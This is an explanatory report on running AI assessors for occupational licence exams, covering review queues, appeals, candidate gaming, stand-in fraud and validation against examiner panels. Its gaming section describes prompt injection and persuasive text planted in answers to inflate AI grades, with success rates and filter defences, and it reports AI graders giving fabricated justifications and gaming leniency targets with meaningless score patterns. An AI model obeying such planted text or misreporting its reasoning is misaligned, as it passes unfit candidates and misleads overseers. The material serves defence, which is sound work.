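A reason such as "AI found no identity check" would reveal the verdict. The times matter because people defer to an AI more when its output is hard to verify, as the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes. Short clips can't replace the whole recording, because the AI may have overlooked an important moment. *Assessment marking using AI with confidence*, a guide from the British vocational awarding body City & Guilds, tells assessors to review every submission in full and holds them accountable for the mark.

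### Settling disagreements

Examiners working independently sometimes disagree badly. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gives an example from the Thai bar exam, in which three human examiners scored the same answer 1, 7 and 8. The harshest gave it a 1 because the candidate had left out the decisive section of the law. Another noticed the omission but accepted the section as implied. Three AI models scored the answer between 5.5 and 6, close to the human average of 5.3, although none of the examiners thought it was a middling answer.

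If two examiners in a licence exam disagree about whether a candidate must name a particular section, averaging their scores would hide that disagreement. They should first identify the requirement on which they differ. A third examiner should then judge that requirement without knowing who said what. If the wording caused the dispute, the examiners responsible for the standard should rewrite it and recheck earlier candidates whom the old wording affected.

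The log should keep every examiner's first and final marks, the reasons for any change, the AI's verdict and version, and the rule that settled the case. If it keeps only the final result, nobody can later tell whether an examiner reviewed the case carefully or just signed off on it.

### Staffing the queue

If 1,000 candidates are assessed each month, 20% are escalated and each case takes 30 minutes to review, examiners will spend 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 100 hours a month on reviews. Blind re-marking of every candidate would take 500 hours.

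The 100 hours cover only one examiner per case. If 30% of the 200 cases need another examiner, that adds 30 hours, and checking 40 of the AI's confident passes adds 20, for a total of 150 hours before any appeals. Even if the hours are few, the body also needs at least three examiners qualified in each specialty, so that a third can decide when two disagree. An appeal after that needs a fourth examiner.

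Suppose the body has enough staff to review 200 cases a month, and a new scenario raises escalations to 250. After six months the backlog is 300 cases, which is six weeks' work. Candidates wait longer to start work, employers complain, and someone will propose letting the AI decide a few more cases by itself.

Lowering the threshold for a pass from 0.985 to 0.95 might let 50 more candidates, with an average 0.97 chance of being competent, pass without review. That would save examiners 25 hours. The earlier example assigned a loss of 20 to a false pass and 0.3 to a review. With those values, passing these candidates has an expected loss of 50 × 20 × 0.03 = 30, compared with 15 for reviewing them. The thresholds also came from tests on marked cases, and a long queue doesn't show that the AI has become more accurate. If a faulty microphone caused the extra escalations, looser thresholds would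 let the AI pass people based on the worst recordings.

The best objection is that a longer queue does raise the cost of a review, because that cost includes the candidate's wait. But for these 50 candidates, the cost would have to double to 0.6 before passing them without review became the better choice. If delays ever do that much harm, the licensing body can set a new threshold openly and test it again. The software should have no access to the length of the queue. In the meantime, the body can bring in more examiners, find the cause of the extra escalations or take fewer bookings. Telling examiners to spend 15 minutes on each case would clear the queue too, but it would also loosen the standard.

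### Checking confident passes

Through escalation, examiners see only the cases the AI was unsure about or a trigger caught, so they never see a candidate whom the AI wrongly passes with 99% confidence and no trigger catches. Suppose the AI passes 700 candidates a month by itself and 14 of them, or 2%, are unfit. If examiners check 40 of the 700 at random, they have about a 55% chance of seeing at least one of the 14 that month, and about a 99% chance over six months.

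The body should draw the sample before it issues licences, so that it can still stop a false pass. It should also put the sampled recordings in the same queue as the escalated ones, without a label, because an examiner who knows that the AI was confident effectively knows its verdict.

The mixture also helps preserve examiners' skill. An examiner who reviews only cases with blocked cameras or borderline calls may forget what ordinary competent performance looks like. Williamson warns that less human marking could reduce assessment expertise, which would leave the process vulnerable if the AI malfunctioned.

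The evidence for such a loss is mixed and comes from medicine. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier study that found doctors' skill had declined after AI arrived. The paper's own trial followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI that pointed out polyps. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before the AI and 27.2% after its removal, which was not a significant change. Inexperienced doctors showed no significant lasting change either. But these doctors still carried out every examination themselves. Examiners who hand four-fifths of their cases to an AI lose far more practice, so having them fully mark some ordinary candidates is a sensible precaution.

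### What candidates should be told

Before booking, candidates should learn which parts of the exam the AI judges, what it records and how to ask for a human examiner. Many will expect the AI to be harsh. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) cites research in which students thought an automatic grader marked more things wrong than a person would, and were less satisfied as a result.

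Reasons that a candidate can check are more useful here than assurances. "Insufficient attention to procedure" gives a failed mechanic nothing to check. A better reason is "Your worksheet lists eight tightened bolts. The wrench logged seven, and the video shows you moving from bolt 5 to bolt 7 at 14:20." Giving this much detail reveals part of the task, which is another reason to use new tasks for resits.

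An AI can justify a mark with a convincing reason that had little to do with its decision. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had models compare pairs of text summaries and explain their choices. They left the summaries unchanged but varied the labels for the kind of software that had written each one, sometimes swapping them or adding an impressive but meaningless badge. The models' justifications changed substantially with the labels. Similarly, an AI assessor that saw "third attempt" on a dispatcher's file might lower the mark because of it but give hesitant questioning as the reason.

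Tapwal and colleagues reduced the problem by making the model write notes on each criterion, citing passages from the source, before it scored the summaries. It could not edit the notes later and had to score from them alone. An exam could copy this order and also hide attempt numbers, names and schools from the AI. Williamson cautions that technical methods for explaining a model's output can mislead too, so an examiner should check every reason for a failure against the recording before the candidate receives it. If the candidate really did miss a bolt, that is sufficient reason to fail them, even if nobody knows what happened inside the model.

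Human reviewers should also have a deadline, such as ten working days for an escalated case and twenty for an appeal. If they miss it, the candidate should get a refund and priority in the queue, but never an automatic pass or fail.

### Appeals

On appeal, an examiner who has not marked the candidate before should mark the recording again without knowing the first verdict. The verdict should be removed from the file, and the recording should go into the ordinary queue without an appeal label. Only failed candidates appeal, so the label would reveal the verdict. After saving the new mark, the examiner can read the candidate's objections and the earlier findings, and answer them in writing.

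A second AI is no substitute for a human reviewer. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* points out that in England, Ofqual's definition of an assessor requires a human both to give marks and to review them. Under Ofqual's *GCE Qualification Level Guidance*, reviewers of school exams determine whether there was a marking error. A licensing body would do better to start by having the work marked afresh, because an examiner looking for an error has to begin from the first result.

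Even accurate appeals correct only false fails, because nobody appeals against a pass. In the earlier example of 100 dispatchers, the AI wrongly failed 4 fit candidates and wrongly passed 3 unfit ones. Suppose all 21 failed candidates appeal to examiners who pass 95% of fit candidates and 10% of unfit ones. On average, the appeals reduce false fails from 4 to 0.2, but the examiners also pass 1.7 of the 17 unfit candidates the AI correctly failed, which raises false passes from 3 to 4.7.

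If the body adjusts its AI assessor only after successful appeals, every adjustment will make the assessor more lenient. To counter this, the body has to record the errors that examiners find among the sampled passes in the same log and adjust the assessor for them in the same way.

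## How candidates can game the assessor and what defends against it

Some of the false passes that examiners find will come from the AI's own mistakes, and others from candidates who game the assessor or cheat. Gaming means winning credit by exploiting how the assessor scores, without showing the skill being tested. Candidates can also cheat in ways that predate AI, such as sending a stand-in. The right defence depends on which weakness the candidate exploits.

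| What the cheat exploits | Example | Why an AI assessor may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring model | A mechanic names four possible causes of a fault, hoping one is right | It may match the right cause and ignore the other three |
| The conversation in an oral exam | A candidate pleads, flatters or fishes for hints | Developers train chat models to be helpful |
| The recording | A nurse turns away from the camera at a step she has forgotten | It has only what the equipment captured |
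| The candidate's identity | A stand-in takes the test | It marks the stand-in's work correctly |
| Leaked questions | A dispatcher already knows that the animal is a snake | A rehearsed performance looks like a skilled one |
| Outside pressure | A school asks for gentler marking | It applies whatever settings people give it |

### Answers built to look right

The most detailed evidence comes from medical schools. The National Board of Medical Examiners, which writes exams for US medical students and doctors, has a system called ACTA that marks short written answers. For each new answer, ACTA finds the most similar answer that people have already marked and gives the new one the same mark if the two are similar enough. One question asks for the most likely diagnosis for a 26-year-old man with tingling fingers, weak legs and no reflexes two weeks after a nose or throat infection. The right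 answer is Guillain-Barré syndrome.

In *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025), Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues used 71 such questions and 36,735 responses from 24,235 students in the US and Canada. They trained ACTA on 70% of the responses and tested it on the rest, where its F1 score was about 0.98 out of 1. They then gave it three kinds of answer that a student who didn't know the diagnosis might try: words copied from the question, a summary of the case written by ChatGPT, and a list that mixed the correct answer with plausible wrong ones. The board's rules count such a list as wrong.

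| Gaming answer | Accepted by ACTA at first | After training on all three kinds | After training on the other two kinds only | Accepted by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied words | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 11% |
| Case summary | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 3% |
| List of answers | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 1% |

The F1 score did not reveal this weakness because few real students had answered in these ways. Lists probably did so well because they contain the wording of a correct answer, and ACTA checks for similar wording.

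Training on gaming answers helped a great deal and left the F1 score on real answers at about 0.98. It also helped against lists and summaries when the researchers left those out of the training, but not against copied words, which ACTA accepted slightly more often than before. An exam body can therefore expect such training to stop the tricks it has thought of and some similar ones, but a new trick may work as well as before.

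Without any special training, GPT-4 accepted only 1% of the lists, but it was tested on just 100 answers of each kind, so that 1% is a single answer. It was also less reliable on real answers, accepting 6% of the wrong ones. All the gaming answers were simulated, and real candidates may be clumsier or more inventive. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues cite an earlier study in which lists fooled a similar system 57% of the time.

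To see what these rates mean for a licence, suppose a nursing candidate needs 4 more marks from the last 12 questions and lists several answers to each. If each list has a 43.5% chance of being accepted, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least 4 marks is

1 − Σ (k = 0 to 3) C(12, k) × 0.435ᵏ × 0.565¹²⁻ᵏ ≈ 84%

If ACTA gives a list the mark on 4.1% of questions, the candidate's chance of getting the 4 marks falls to about 0.1%. At 6.7%, the rate when ACTA had never seen lists in training, the chance is about 0.6%. The lists in the study always included the right answer, and writing such lists takes some knowledge. If only two-thirds of the candidate's lists include it, each list has a 29% chance of earning a mark at ACTA's original rate, and the candidate still has about a 48% chance of getting the 4 marks.

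A simpler defence against lists is to accept only one answer. The question can state this limit, and the answer box can be too short for four diagnoses. In an oral test, the examiner or the AI can ask which cause the mechanic would check first. The one-answer rule suits only questions that ask for a single cause, because listing possible causes is a normal part of tracing a fault, and a mechanic who does so when asked for "likely causes" is not gaming the test.

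### Two studies that found resistance

In *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (January 2026), Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues reported much less cause for concern. They had two AI models play the candidate on 3,565 difficult questions, while four models marked each response against a reference answer. The candidates gave long-winded answers, hedged between several possibilities when unsure, or began with the right answer and then contradicted it. All three tactics lowered the average score with nearly every marker. The exception was Gemma-2-2B, a very small model, which gave inflated scores on one set of questions.

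Marking answers as right or wrong was safer than giving partial credit. On the set with the hardest questions, hedging turned a wrong mark into a right one in at most 9.4% of attempts. With partial credit, it raised the score in 13% to 49% of attempts, depending on the models. The 9.4% is a share of all attempts, including those where the plain answer was already right, so a candidate who doesn't know the answer would gain more often. Still, the result broadly agrees with GPT-4's near-perfect record on lists. A language model given the whole answer seems to detect the contradictions that ACTA's search for similar wording missed.

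Padding is also much less effective than it was. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) re-scored 545 altered responses to a test of judgement and teamwork, using a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Pasting in a second copy of the response lowered the average from 3.11 to 2.82 on a scale of 1 to 5. In an earlier system that they cite, the same trick raised scores by 0.93 on a scale of 1 to 6. Restating the scenario made no difference, and off-topic answers scored much lower. Adding one stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised the average slightly, to 3.28. Walsh and Ivan did not test several such sentences together, which training schools would certainly try. Both work for the company that makes the test, and the test is mainly used to give students low-stakes feedback.

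The two studies are good reasons to prefer a capable language model to a similarity matcher for scoring free-text answers, but neither tested answers that contain instructions to the model.

### Instructions hidden in an answer

Prompt injection is text or speech in a candidate's answer that the AI treats as an instruction. It poses little risk to a system like ACTA, which follows no instructions. But a language model receives the marking guide and the candidate's answer as one stream of text, so it can treat part of the answer as part of the guide.

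In *Important You should give me full credits!* (June 2026), Li, Filippov and colleagues tested five AI graders on 30 school and university questions, with 100 real student answers to each. They planted three kinds of text in the answers: instructions written by hand, instructions that another AI had refined by trial and error, and a long series of invented marking examples. They assumed the student knew neither the questions nor which model was marking. On average, the planted text raised the mark 56.9% of the time.

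Success rates varied widely by model. Hand-written instructions worked every time on Llama-3.1-8B, 84–91% of the time on Gemini-3-Flash, 64–99% on GPT-5-mini and 39–92% on Qwen3-4B, depending on the set of questions. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, both the hand-written and the refined instructions worked less than 10% of the time, but the invented examples raised Claude's marks 20–72% of the time.

This study counts any rise in the mark as a success, however small, and some marks rise by chance when a model marks the same answer again. The refined instructions raised GPT-5-mini's marks in more than a fifth of cases on every set, but they raised the average mark by at most 3% of the scale. The 56.9% is therefore not the share of failing candidates who would pass. The difference between a higher mark and a pass hardly matters for the weaker models, since hand-written instructions raised Llama's marks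 by 40% to 83% of the scale.

Li and colleagues tried two defences. The first, warning the grader about manipulation, changed the marks of honest answers by less than 1%, but planted text still worked more than 30% of the time on most models other than Claude. The position of the warning may matter. In Qwen3-4B, a warning before the student's answer cut the model's attention to the planted text by 54.5%, while warnings after the answer cut it by about 30%.

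The second defence was a separate filter that reads each answer before the grader does. The best one, PIGuard, caught 94% of answers with hand-written instructions, 88% of those with refined ones and 78% of those with invented examples. Another filter caught 96% of the hand-written kind but only 3% of the invented examples, so a vendor's figure for one kind of attack is weak evidence of how well a filter catches the others. Even with PIGuard, the invented examples raised marks 15–23% of the time. That estimate assumes that each answer the filter catches gets the mark it would have had without the planted text, which in practice would take a human marker.

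Newer models have appeared since June, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, which the independent tester Artificial Analysis compared in November. They may well resist gaming better, but the five models in the study varied too much to assume so. An exam body needs results for the exact model and marking guide it uses, and new results after each update.

In a practical exam, planted text could arrive through the microphone, a worksheet or a label within view of a camera. The certifying body can close some of these routes easily. If candidates type into its own plain-text box, they can't submit a file containing text that a human reviewer wouldn't see. A length limit also leaves no room for a long series of invented examples. And if ordinary code checks a wrench reading against a tolerance, planted text can't change the result.

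### Pleading, flattery and fishing for hints

A candidate can influence an AI marker with persuasive language, without giving it orders. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 AI judges on wrong solutions to maths problems, with persuasive language added. All 14 gave inflated scores. GPT-4o was the most robust, but its scores rose by up to 4.2%. A rise of that size across a whole exam would lift a candidate from 72 to the pass mark of 75. These judges are more than a year old, so newer ones may behave differently. Maths also has clear right answers, so a judgement such as "gave calm and clear instructions" could be easier to sway.

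The best protection is to have one AI question the candidate and another mark the answers. In an oral test for mechanics, the second AI can mark the transcript after a filter has removed remarks about the candidate's sick child or the examiner's kindness. The filter should remove as little as possible, and reviewers should be able to see what it took out. Marking one criterion at a time also helps to stop a good impression on one criterion from raising the marks for others. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, did this with Estonian school essays, submitting each essay nine times so that the model's marks for different criteria could not affect each other.

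Candidates can fish for hints in the AI's replies. A mechanic might say, "So I'd disconnect the battery first?" If the AI replies "Good" when the answer is right and "Are you sure?" when it is wrong, the candidate can work through the whole procedure by guessing. Human examiners give similar hints through their facial expressions, but candidates can't spend weeks beforehand practising reading one examiner's face, as they could with the replies of a widely available AI.

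The talking system should therefore use the same neutral reply whether the answer is right or wrong, and the marking rules should say what happens when a candidate changes an answer. The system also shouldn't be given the marking guide, so that it can't reveal what's in it. In a simulated emergency call, the AI that plays the caller needs to be told that the patient is on the kitchen floor and breathing strangely, but not that the dispatcher should start CPR instructions. If a candidate asks the caller what the protocol recommends, the AI should answer as a frightened, confused person would.

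### Tricks with the recording

A mechanic who can't reach one of eight bolts can tighten an easy one twice, and the wrench will log the expected eight readings. If the video doesn't show which bolt the wrench was on, an examiner can test two finished bolts, chosen at random so the candidate doesn't know which ones to expect. This check has only a one-in-four chance of finding a single skipped bolt.

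Candidates can also game the free repeat for a step that the cameras missed. A nurse who realises she forgot to check the wristband could lean across the camera to get another chance. Removing the free repeat would punish everyone with a faulty camera, so it is better to give the repeat with a new patient and an examiner in the room.

Repeatedly blocking the camera is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove cheating. If candidates accidentally hide 3% of steps, the chance of hiding at least three of five critical steps by accident is about 1 in 4,000. But that calculation treats the steps as independent, and a left-handed nurse may block a badly placed camera every time.

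Video that candidates record themselves is far weaker evidence, since they can edit it, stage it or submit footage of somebody else's hands. Driving-test agents at Mohali reused old videos, which didn't require AI. A licensing body should use its own cameras and reveal the task only after recording has started.

### Stand-ins and live help

The largest recent case in the three occupations involved nurses at a supervised test centre. Nurses who trained abroad and want to work in the UK take a computer-based test of numeracy and clinical knowledge. At the Yunnik centre in Ibadan, Nigeria, many candidates finished implausibly fast. Pearson VUE, the company responsible for the test, found no system error or cyber-attack and concluded that one or more stand-ins had been taking tests there, according to NMC (2026), an appeal decision from the UK's Nursing and Midwifery Council. An independent analyst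 then compared the centre's completion times with those elsewhere in Nigeria and around the world.

The council chose a threshold that only about 1 test in 2,500 would normally beat. For the 2021 version of the test, that meant 5.5 minutes or less for numeracy, or 21.5 minutes or less for the clinical part, as NMC (2026) explains in a separate case. The council treated results this fast as initial evidence of fraud. It also declared every result from the centre invalid, including the slow ones, because it could no longer trust any of them. According to RCNi's *Nigerian test centre fraud*, the investigation involved nearly 2,000 nurses.

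An accurate AI assessor would not have stopped the stand-ins, because their answers were presumably right. Only the timing revealed them, so an assessor should record how long each step takes, even if time doesn't count toward the score.

Remote exams add the danger of live help, from a person or an AI that reads the screen and supplies answers. Two large exam bodies outside the three occupations gave up on most remote testing in 2026:

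- **ACCA**, which qualifies accountants, has held its scheduled exams in centres since March, except in countries that have none (ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* gives the security of remote exams as the reason). Its chief executive said that cheating had outpaced the safeguards, and Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026) reports that ACCA saw AI as bringing the problem to a "tipping point".
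- **The LSAT**, the US law school admission test, returned to centres in August. ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* links the move to cheating services in mainland China. Some reportedly used software that let stand-ins take the test from other countries, including Canada and the US, according to FindLaw.

LSAC, the council that runs the LSAT, says that about 40% of candidates tested remotely, but they accounted for most of the scores it held back for checks. So a remote candidate was more than 1.5 times as likely to have a score held as one in a test centre. A held score isn't proof of cheating, and some of the gap may come from closer checks on remote candidates.

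Returning to test centres makes exams harder to reach for some honest candidates. PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* mentions an accountancy student with a 280-mile round trip. Krinsky reports in *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle* that the LSAT still allows remote testing, with a person watching live, for people who live more than 180 miles or three hours from a centre and for some with medical needs. That seems a reasonable model for the written part of a licence in a rural area.

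Other licensing bodies are moving toward online exams. ASWB, the association behind US social work licensing exams, began a pilot of online exams in March 2026. NCSBN's *The Necessity of Innovation* (2025) describes an online version of the NCLEX in development, partly because the pandemic closed test centres and cut off the supply of new nurses. NCSBN's chief executive said existing remote exams did not meet its security standard and the online version would not launch in 2026.

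Centres also have trouble with new devices. In June, the head of Ofqual warned that it had to move quickly against smart glasses (Kenney, *Ofqual must move 'fast' on smart tech cheating*, 2026). By November, exam boards in England had been told to train exam supervisors before the following summer to spot wearable technology (Tes, *Exam boards race to train staff to stop cheating using wearable tech*, 2026).

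Live help is a greater threat to the dispatcher's exam than to the mechanic's or the nurse's. An AI in a mechanic's glasses can supply a torque value, but the mechanic is allowed to look that up in the manual anyway and still has to do the work. A nurse has to give the injection herself. A dispatcher's job is almost entirely saying the right thing into a headset, so an unfit candidate could pass the whole exam by repeating what a hidden voice tells them. Dispatch candidates should take the exam at a test centre, using its computer and headset, after staff have checked for smart glasses and earpieces.

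### Leaked questions

Candidates tell each other and training schools which scenarios they faced. Suppose an exam draws 3 scenarios for each candidate from a pool of 10. If ten candidates describe theirs to the next class, they will reveal about 97% of the pool on average (1 − 0.7¹⁰). With a pool of 100, they will reveal about 26%.

An AI can help enlarge the pool of scenarios by varying ones that experts have already approved. Each variation should change what the candidate ought to do. If a snakebite becomes a dog bite, a dispatcher who has memorised the snakebite advice will give the wrong instruction about raising the limb. Moving the snakebite to a different street wouldn't catch that dispatcher, because the correct advice stays the same. Experts still have to check that the versions are equally difficult.

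A leak should also show in the results. If candidates from one school suddenly do much better on old scenarios but no better on new ones, the school has probably got hold of the old ones. Mixing new scenarios into every exam makes this comparison possible.

The exam body also has to keep outsiders from using its tasks. Its contract with an AI vendor should bar the vendor from training models on the scenarios or marking guides. Otherwise, a candidate could practise with a model trained on the exam material.

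### Pressure to pass people

Candidates can only influence what they submit, but a school or an employer may be able to influence the assessor itself. A nursing school's reputation depends on its pass rate, and a short-staffed dispatch centre wants its trainees certified quickly. Either can press for leniency without asking for a false pass, by complaining that the AI is harsh, choosing the vendor with the highest pass rate, or asking for a small change to the instructions.

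Giving an assessor targets for its results is especially harmful. Orfanos and Kopoin (2026), in *Leveraging AI for Competency Assessments*, had three AI models write 144 exercises for trainee actuaries, then used two graders from each model to score them. They gave one grader in each pair targets for how lenient and how spread out its scores should be. They report that graders could meet such targets with repetitive patterns of scores that had no relation to the quality of the work. An AI assessor told to pass about 80% of candidates might also meet its target without regard to their competence, and the pass rate would look normal.

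The graders also favoured exercises written by models from their own family, even when they weren't told who had written them. If that carries over to exams, a candidate who secretly gets help from an AI in the grader's family might gain extra marks for style, in addition to getting the right answers.

A less obvious way to game the assessment is to choose which recording to submit. If a school films three practice calls and submits only the best, it has given the candidate three attempts and reported one. As with resits, this can more than double the chance that a candidate just below the standard passes by luck. The school should have to register each assessment before it starts, and every registered attempt should count.

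People who gain from a high pass rate should have no control over the AI's instructions, thresholds or pass mark. Any change should need approval from two people at the licensing body, one of them an expert examiner, and the log should record who asked for it. The examiners who handle escalated cases need the same protection, because a reviewer paid by the school can reverse the AI's correct decisions.

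### Which defences to put first

Some defences work even against tricks that nobody has thought of, and they accuse no one. Those should come first:

1. **Control the room and check identity.** Use the exam body's own equipment, and match each candidate's face to their documents at the start and after every break. Print the photo taken at the exam on the licence, so that an employer can notice on the first day if a stranger took the test.
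2. **Ask for evidence that is hard to fake.** Prefer finished work to descriptions of work, allow one answer where one is needed, and change the facts that determine the right action.
3. **Limit what the candidate's words can reach.** Keep the talking and marking systems apart, let code do the checks that need no judgement, and have fixed rules combine the answers.
4. **Prepare for known tricks.** Train or instruct the AI against them, filter for injected instructions, and plant examples of gaming in the tests that the assessor has to pass before use.
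5. **Look for patterns across candidates.** Compare times, wording and pass rates between schools and centres.
6. **Investigate individuals.** A person should do this, with the recording and the candidate's own account.

A filter does nothing to stop a stand-in from taking the assessment for a candidate, and most of its alarms may be false. These are reasons for a small certifying body not to buy one first, even though it is the easiest defense to install.

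### The cost of a false accusation

Li and colleagues' figures imply that PIGuard wrongly flags about 0.4% of honest answers. Suppose 1,000 candidates each give 12 answers, and 5 of them plant an instruction in one answer. The filter would catch 4 or 5 of the planted instructions but also flag about 48 honest answers, so more than nine in ten flagged answers would be honest. The false-flag rate could be higher for dispatchers, because their job involves giving instructions. A dispatcher might reasonably say "Mark this one as top priority" during a call, and a filter tuned on school essays might mistake that for an instruction to the grader. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues also warn that defences against gaming may penalise the ordinary language of non-native speakers.

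The threshold for fast tests has the same limitation. If 1 in 2,500 honest candidates would finish faster than the threshold, it will flag about 40 honest candidates in every 100,000. Among the nearly 2,000 nurses at Yunnik, it would flag about one by chance. Hundreds of fast results at one centre are therefore strong evidence that something was wrong there, but weaker evidence about any one nurse, who might have been quick, been well drilled or had leaked questions.

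An accusation of cheating can end a career. Western Post's *Nigerian nurses in the UK ‘suffering’ following CBT fraud allegations* reports that some nurses lost their jobs and visas and fell into debt. By then, 16 people had admitted that a stand-in was involved, and the council had removed 7 nurses from its register and refused 185 applications. Legalbrief's *Nigerian nurses slam council test cheating claims* (2024) reports that more than 100 of the accused asked the UK's health secretary to help correct "a significant injustice". Some of them may have cheated, but an honest nurse who had finished the test quickly would have had little except her word to defend herself with.

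The council was right to separate an invalid result from a finding of fraud, and other bodies should do the same. To declare a result invalid, a certifying body needs only good reason to doubt the test. It can hold the result, tell the candidate why, and offer a free, closely supervised retest within days, without recording an accusation or telling the employer that it suspects fraud. The retest protects the public whether or not anyone cheated, because an unfit candidate will probably fail it.

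A nurse who passes the retest has proved she is competent, but if she sent a stand-in to the earlier test, she has still deceived the regulator. The body should conclude that she did so only if it has evidence about her in particular, such as a photo from the test centre that shows someone else. She should see that evidence and have a chance to answer it in front of someone who had no part in raising the suspicion.

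## How to validate the assessor against expert examiners and keep checking it

Thresholds, review queues and defences against gaming are of little use if the AI assessor marks badly. To check its marking, the licensing body has to compare its verdicts with those of expert examiners on the same performances, both before launch and for as long as the assessor is in use. The comparison can be no more reliable than the examiners' verdicts, so the first step is to make sure those verdicts are sound.

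### Building the reference decisions

One examiner's opinion is a poor standard for validating an AI assessor. Halldale's *EATS Data* (2025) describes a study in which airline pilot instructors gave 2,662 ratings to videos whose correct assessments had been set in advance. When the pilot in the video needed more training, only 67.7% of the instructors said so, including those who named the wrong weakness. When the pilot needed none, 28.2% still said more training was needed. The figures come from the head of a company, conavitra, who was arguing for more instructor training. Mechanics' examiners may do better or worse.

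Taking a majority vote helps only a little. If three instructors each had an independent 32.3% chance of missing the problem, the majority would still miss it 25% of the time. Examiners therefore need to agree on the standard before they judge and discuss their differences afterwards.

Whole groups of examiners can also be stricter than others. *Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2021) studied a practical exam at a UK medical school in which eight groups of examiners marked 113 students at 12 stations. Each student met only one group, so a low score could mean a weak student or a strict group. To separate the two, the researchers also had examiners from every group mark the same videos. For students of equal ability, the strictest group would have given an average of 68.8%, and the most lenient 75.9%. Correcting for this would have changed the result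 of 1 to 18 students, depending on the pass mark, with a median of 6. However, *Variance due to the examination conditions and factors associated with success* found that differences between examiners at a French medical school were well below the recommended limit.

A panel for a licence exam could work like this:

1. The examiners mark a few practice recordings together, and fix any wording they read differently. These recordings stay out of the test.
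2. At least three examiners judge each performance alone, one requirement at a time. They don't see the AI's result, each other's marks, or the candidate's name, school or attempt number.
3. The software applies the exam's pass rule to each examiner's answers and compares the results.
4. Where examiners differ on a requirement that could change the result, they discuss it, each pointing to a moment in the recording and a line in the standard. Then they vote again in private.
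5. If they still can't agree, the body records the case as disputed and doesn't force a verdict.

Disputed cases are also useful, because the AI should escalate candidates on whom qualified examiners disagree. The body should report results with and without these cases. It should also keep the marks from the second step to measure how often a single examiner differs from the final panel. An AI that differs from the panel 4% of the time is more attractive if single examiners differ 9% of the time than if they differ 2%.

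#### How the American Board of Radiology does it

The board's oral exams, held by video, show how to standardise judgements before combining them. Committees decide in advance which essential points a candidate should mention in each case, and examiners meet before and after the exam to agree on a common standard (Newell, Spies and colleagues, 2025, *ABR Oral Exam Scoring Processes Reduce Subjectivity*). Examiners need five years' experience after their own certification (Wagner, 2026, *New Oral Examiner Training Methods to Enhance Process*).

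*An Explanation of ABR Oral Exam Scoring* (Wagner, Newell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American Board of Radiology scores its oral exams. Examiners give each case a whole number from 68 ("absolutely unsatisfactory") to 72 ("outstanding"), with 70 as satisfactory. A candidate passes a category, such as neuroradiology, if the average is at least 70, so scores of 69, 70, 70, 70 and 71 are enough. Very rarely, a candidate fails a category because of one dangerous answer, whatever the other scores are. Examiners commit to their scores before seeing anyone else's. In most disciplines one examiner marks a whole category, but in medical physics five examiners each ask one question from every category, and the board averages their scores.

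Candidates who fail one or two categories go to a meeting of the examiners who tested them, which can only change a fail to a pass. This is the wrong rule for reference decisions, though it may be a kind way to run an exam. If the panel can't overturn a pass, one examiner's lenient mistake goes uncorrected, and an AI that makes the same mistake is scored as correct.

#### Checklists, verdicts and wording

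Examiners agree more readily on narrow requirements than on whether someone is competent. In *The Effect of Evaluator Training on Inter- and Intrarater Reliability*, Holland, Tiffany and colleagues (2020) had 75 US nursing teachers rate videos of students in simulations. Agreement on the total checklist score was between 0.87 and 0.97 (1 is perfect) for teachers who received full training, and between 0.57 and 0.86 for those who received only a basic orientation. The fully trained teachers' judgments of whether the student was competent had a kappa (agreement beyond chance) between −0.05 and 0.30.

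Part of that last, very poor result may come from the statistic. Holland and colleagues calculated kappa separately for each video, and when 20 people judge a single performance, the usual formula gives −0.053 whether they split 10–10 or 19–1. We therefore can't tell from the figures how many teachers disagreed, only that people with similar checklist scores did not all reach the same verdict. That disagreement is a good reason to have the panel judge requirements and let the exam's pass rule determine the verdict.

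Better wording can remove some disagreements. *Development of a pain management competency assessment for physiotherapy students* reports that deleting or clarifying ambiguous items in a practical assessment raised agreement from 0.66–0.83 to 0.73–0.86. *Junior Neurology Residents Achieve Competency but Not Mastery* found agreement of 0.96 on critical actions in simulated strokes. The remaining disputes were about things nobody had defined, such as whether a doctor had to name the affected side of the brain during the first examination or could do it later. It is harder to get agreement on whether care was appropriate. In *Development and validation of a data abstracting tool* (2005), a thesis on ambulance care records, reviewers agreed poorly on every question about whether treatment was appropriate or followed protocol.

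#### Evidence the AI doesn't have

Examiners who judge from the same video as the AI share its blind spots. A whole panel watching a mechanic on screen may wrongly agree with the AI that a safety wire looks taut. So for at least some test cases, examiners should handle the finished work or watch in person from a better angle. Dispatch examiners should have both the audio and the software's timeline of keystrokes and selections, which IAED Journal's *Common Sense and Case Review* counts among a call reviewer's most valuable tools.

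### Choosing the cases

If 5% of candidates are unfit, a certifying body's panel has to judge about 6,000 ordinary candidates to find 300 unfit ones. Few programmes for dispatchers or mechanics could do that.

Reviewing only the people the AI failed hides its false passes, and reviewing a smaller share of passes than fails understates the false-pass rate unless the results are weighted. Suppose an AI passes 900 of 1,000 candidates and fails 100. A panel reviews all 100 fails and finds that 40 are unfit. It also reviews 90 of the 900 passes, chosen at random, and finds 2 unfit. Among the reviewed cases, the AI passed 2 of 42 unfit candidates, or 5%. But each reviewed pass represents ten passes, so the AI probably passed about 20 of 60 unfit candidates, or 33%.

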